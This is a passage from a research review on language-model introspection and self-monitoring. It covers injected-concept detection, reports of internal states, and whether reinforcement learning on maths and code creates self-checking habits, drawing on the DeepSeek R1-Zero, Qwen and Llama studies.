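After training, none of the models gave false alarms on trials without an injection. The larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models did better than the smaller ones, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so model family mattered as well as size. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections, even though all of them had already been through ordinary post-training, so ordinary post-training does not guarantee the ability. These injections affected only one position in the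 prompt, which may have made them harder to notice than injections that continue throughout the answer.

The models also learned a fairly narrow skill. The trained Gemma model had learned to recognise a certain kind of injection rather than disturbance in general. It detected most patterns that pointed in roughly the same direction as those it had trained on. When the researchers used other methods to extract patterns that pointed in very different directions, it detected at most 9% of them.

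Model size also has an uneven effect on reports of learned preferences. In experiments by Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices, which was worse than random. The larger Gemma 4 model didn't show the long delay seen in the largest Qwen model.

### Reporting what ordinary training never reveals

Geiping trained models to report internal states that vary naturally, rather than artificial injections, such as which of a layer's experts (its small sub-networks) ranked highest for a given word. The main model, LFM2.5-8B, has 32 experts in each such layer, so random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time. Always naming the most common expert for that word and layer would be right 19% of the time. The trained model was right about 65% of the time, and 54% of the time on questions where the most common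 expert was the wrong answer, so it hadn't just memorised which expert usually handles each word.

Models from the Qwen, GLM and Olmo families also learned the task, with varying success. Other internal facts were harder to learn. When asked what share of the weight went to the leading expert, LFM2.5 was right at most 8.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for always giving the most common answer. When two experts were so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decided which ranked higher, it could usually name one of the two but could only guess which one ranked higher.

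The skill hardly transferred to other kinds of self-monitoring. After training on questions about experts, LFM2.5 reported just over 1% of injected concepts, compared with none before. One version trained on questions about its next-word probabilities reported 20.6%, but it gave false alarms even more often, on 34.9% of trials without an injection. On Binder's self-prediction tasks, all the trained versions scored within about three percentage points of the original model's 41.3%.

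A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report low-level states such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary finetuning, the reports were accurate on unaltered activations. But when the team replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other information that varied with it.

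Tang and colleagues largely corrected this by including replaced values in the training, so that the other information no longer gave the right answer. The reports didn't improve for neurons or layers left out of the training. Geiping ran a similar check by changing which experts a model used. The models trained on their own conversations stayed above chance in most versions of this test, but not when Geiping replaced the top expert with a random one. So introspective reports can depend on a specific kind of training even when ordinary finetuning is enough to make them accurate.

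### How many independent cases are there?

Finished models from at least five families can report injections to some degree, but there is much less evidence about where the ability comes from. In Gemma and Olmo, it appears during post-training, which fits the failure of the base models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Only Olmo provides strong evidence that preference optimisation is responsible. The Gemma reruns used Olmo's preference pairs, so the two sets of reruns applied the same recipe to two starting points.

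No one has found exactly the same circuit in another model family either. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identified a similar two-part organisation in three smaller models, but both parts consist of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. The first part contains about 3% to 4% of a model's heads, and the second contains one or two. In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, no single attention head was critical, and removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection.

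The difference may come from the tasks, since naming a position depends more than answering yes or no on moving information through the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that detection signals fade in the final layers of a larger Qwen model and a Llama model. This fading would fit a late default "no", but they didn't trace the components responsible. In the Gemma 2 model from *Steering Awareness*, different injected patterns gradually turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the layers, and no small group of attention heads was necessary.

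Models also differ in what they detect. Gemma 3 27B always reported injections of the concept "garlic" and never those of "irony" or "karma", while Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. If separate model families detect injections through different mechanisms, that would strengthen the case for convergence, just as differences in how hearing organs develop in insects and vertebrates support the view that hearing evolved convergently. But these studies used different tasks, layers and methods of analysis, any of which could make similar mechanisms look different.

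The ability seems fairly easy to produce, at least in Olmo. Training worked with pairs from almost any domain and with more than one contrastive loss, and the supervised stage wasn't needed. Many alternative histories of AI development would probably include some training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. But this evidence suggests that if a developer had trained Olmo only to imitate good answers, the resulting assistant would often report injected thoughts when there were none.

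## Does training on reasoning create the habit of self-checking?

Catching its own mistakes can directly earn a model a reward, unlike noticing an injected concept. In reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code on test cases, so the model can practise on millions of attempts without anyone grading them. If reward alone can create any form of self-monitoring, it is most likely to create written self-checking.

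### How a reward for right answers can favour checking

Suppose a model's first attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*. It then checks its work. The check turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *c*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *d*. The model's chance of ending up right is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*.

With *c* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.05, checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 62.5% on a hard problem, but lowers it from 95% to about 92% on an easy one. Checking therefore helps most where first attempts often fail, and it helps only if the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

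The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scores answer *i* by its reward *r*ᵢ relative to the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If checking helped to produce the four right answers, the model will check more often. But if all 16 are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. So this kind of training can make checking more common only if the model already checks occasionally.

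### The "aha moment" and its critics

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The only rewards were for correct final answers and for following a set format. A short prompt told the model to reason before answering, but not how. During training, its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

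The word "wait" also suddenly became more common in R1-Zero's reasoning. In one solution, the model broke off halfway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives were enough for a model to develop reflection and other advanced strategies without being taught how to solve problems.

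Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether models had the habit before they were trained on reasoning. They gave 500 maths questions to base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. To detect reflection, they searched the answers for a short list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer separately. They combined the two methods because each made mistakes. For example, one answer contained "check again" but was only trying values of *k* in turn, without reconsidering anything.

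Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. Different model families also favoured different phrases, and Liu and colleagues suspect this comes from differences in their pretraining text.

Their measure shows that the habit existed, but not that it was common. They counted a question if at least one of eight answers contained reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its answers would be counted as reflecting on about 34% of the questions. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning evidently amplified a habit the base model already had.

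*Logic-RL* (2025) reports a case that seems to favour DeepSeek's account. After training with rule-based rewards, a model wrote that it was not entirely sure and should re-check a step, which it had not done before. But a habit can be too rare to notice before training and still occur often enough during training to be rewarded. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training (16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, over 10,400 steps). A habit that occurred in one answer in 10,000 would have appeared about 500 times, even if it had never become more frequent.

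The growing length of R1-Zero's answers is weak evidence of self-checking. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, after which both length and accuracy jumped. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO, the training algorithm, wrongly divides each answer's score by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 4,000 words therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per word of one with 1,000 words, so training favours long wrong answers whether or not they contain more checking. When Liu and colleagues corrected the algorithm and used it on a small Qwen model, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not suffer.

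Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reflection more frequent. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the model wrote "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively" no more often than before. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) compares four attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result in models that process images. Two of the four produced an aha moment. R1-V and R1-Multimodal-Journey started from the same Qwen model, but only R1-Multimodal-Journey reported one, so the starting model doesn't fully determine the outcome.

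A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model learned what the reward was for. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 percentage points on a maths test when researchers rewarded right answers, and 15.8 points when they assigned rewards at random. Llama and Olmo models showed no such effect. Much of Qwen's improvement apparently came from bringing out abilities it already had, though these figures measure accuracy, not self-checking.

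### Two lineages under the same reward

Researchers can separate the effect of the reward from that of the base model by giving different base models identical training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are about the same size, in this way. Both were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

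The team had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the models' answers: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four substantially more often than Llama. It also did them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size. The larger Llama showed most of the habits more often than the small one but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's score rose along with its verification and backtracking, while the small Llama continued to do little of either.

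Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen habits, finetuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They also tried extra pretraining on mathematical web pages.

| Llama's preparation before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
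|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples with backtracking and other habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same habits, but only wrong answers | As good as with right answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical text with hardly any of the habits | Little improvement |

Some of the examples with meaningless reasoning were as long as the real ones, so extra room to write can't explain the gain. The examples with wrong answers worked because they only had to supply the habits, and the later reward indicated which answers were right.

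When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning also made it verify and backtrack more, and set subgoals and work backwards less. Setting subgoals and working backwards both persisted, however, when the examples had paired them only with backtracking.

The experiment with mathematical text bears most directly on pretraining. In a sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical collections, the team found that verification and backtracking were rare. They built one set of documents that contained these habits and another that almost entirely lacked them. Each set had 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount for pretraining. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format of questions, thoughts and answers, but its instructions for the first set also explicitly asked for the habits. Qwen therefore partly wrote the text Llama learned from, just as Claude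 wrote the earlier examples. Because Llama acquired the habits from other model families, its success doesn't count as a case of the habits arising independently.

Qwen's head start may have a similar source. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question even without a prompt that set up a conversation. They suspect that the models' pretraining included questions joined to answers, which would be close to supervised finetuning. They also found that reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on five maths tests only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical text, reinforcement learning raised the model's average from 6.0% to 14.8%. That text wasn't chosen for its self-checking, so some of the gain could come from the model getting better at mathematics.

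### Does the checking change the answer?

A model can write "let me check" and then repeat its mistake, or check without saying so. Early in training, Gandhi's Qwen model would write that 8 × 35 is 280 and that this was too high. Later it tried combinations without such comments until one worked. A count of these phrases would have shown a decline in checking, although the model was still rejecting wrong candidates.

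Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained reflection. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected and collected 100 answers to each. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison could understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

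Removing the reflection avoids that problem. According to Vauban's research brief *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs*, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated what training on reasoning had added to a model's layers. About 2.4% of the added features related to hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm". Switching these features off halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy, except on the hardest tests. This roughly matches the formula for checking, since a check has little to correct when the first attempt is usually right.

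Models don't seem to adjust their checking to the difficulty of the problem. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examined four open reasoning models on four sets of maths problems, and found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of all steps. The share was highest on MATH500, although its problems are easier than those from AIME. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more checks, because easy problems need fewer steps. Three checks in nine steps make up a third, while ten checks in 40 steps make up a quarter. Still, a model that monitored its progress well would have little reason to spend a third of an easy solution on checking.

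Other research also points to poor monitoring. The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* describes a study by Kargupta and colleagues (2025) that compared 18 models with people who thought aloud while solving the same problems. The models often checked claims they had already verified, while the people spent more of their effort on strategy and needed far fewer words. *Double-Checker* (2025), also discussed in the essay, found that reasoning models often failed to produce useful criticism of their own solutions and repeated the same error. A modest amount of training on criticism, combined with structured rounds of revision, greatly improved their performance on difficult maths problems.

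In their survey of metacognition, Gabrielle Liu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models sometimes reinforce their errors through flawed reflection and end up highly confident in them. Training on reasoning also doesn't reliably improve other forms of self-monitoring. The essay reports that on AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable questions, reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a confident answer anyway.

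Part of the problem is that models make poor use of information they have. The essay also describes Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained simple classifiers to predict from a reasoning model's activations whether its answer was correct. An outside program could use these predictions to stop the reasoning early without losing accuracy. On its own, the model kept reasoning, apparently without using this information. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may monitor themselves better.

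A model can also reduce mistakes by making several separate attempts and picking the best or most common answer, instead of revising one attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that separate attempts beat backtracking on Countdown, the game Gandhi and colleagues used, but lost to it on Sudoku. The need to avoid mistakes is widespread, but there is more than one workable way to meet it, and the better one depends on the task. This makes it harder to argue that self-checking is inevitable.

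### Reward, text or both?

Base models already contain signs of the habit. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to find a direction associated with backtracking. When they added this direction to the activations of a reasoning model finetuned from that base, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and backtracked. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect, and random noise had only a slight effect on the reasoning model. Pretraining apparently supplied the representation, and later training connected it to behaviour. Models' ability to detect injected concepts seems to develop in a similar way.

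Frequent self-checking depends on both the reward and earlier exposure to the habit. Llama received the same reward as Qwen but hardly developed the habit, while base models that had the exposure but not the reward checked themselves only occasionally. The exposure doesn't have to come from pretraining, since 1,000 examples from another model worked just as well. Exposure is also hard to avoid, because people sometimes correct themselves when they explain their reasoning in writing.

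Llama's examples of backtracking played much the same role as the earlier mutation that made it easier for Lenski's bacteria to evolve the use of citrate. But Minnich's bacteria evolved it quickly under stronger selection, and a model with more than 3 billion parameters or more than 250 training steps might likewise need less preparation. R1-Zero had far more training, but its base model already showed self-reflection. Neither DeepSeek's experiment nor Gandhi's rules out that reward could create the habit in a large model whose pretraining text contained no self-correction.

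The evidence that reward produces *effective* checking is weaker. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model checked it once, five times or not at all, so a useless check doesn't reduce the reward as long as it doesn't change the answer and fits within the length limit. A developer who wants a model to check only when it is likely to be wrong has to train for that separately, for instance by penalizing length or by training the model on good criticism.
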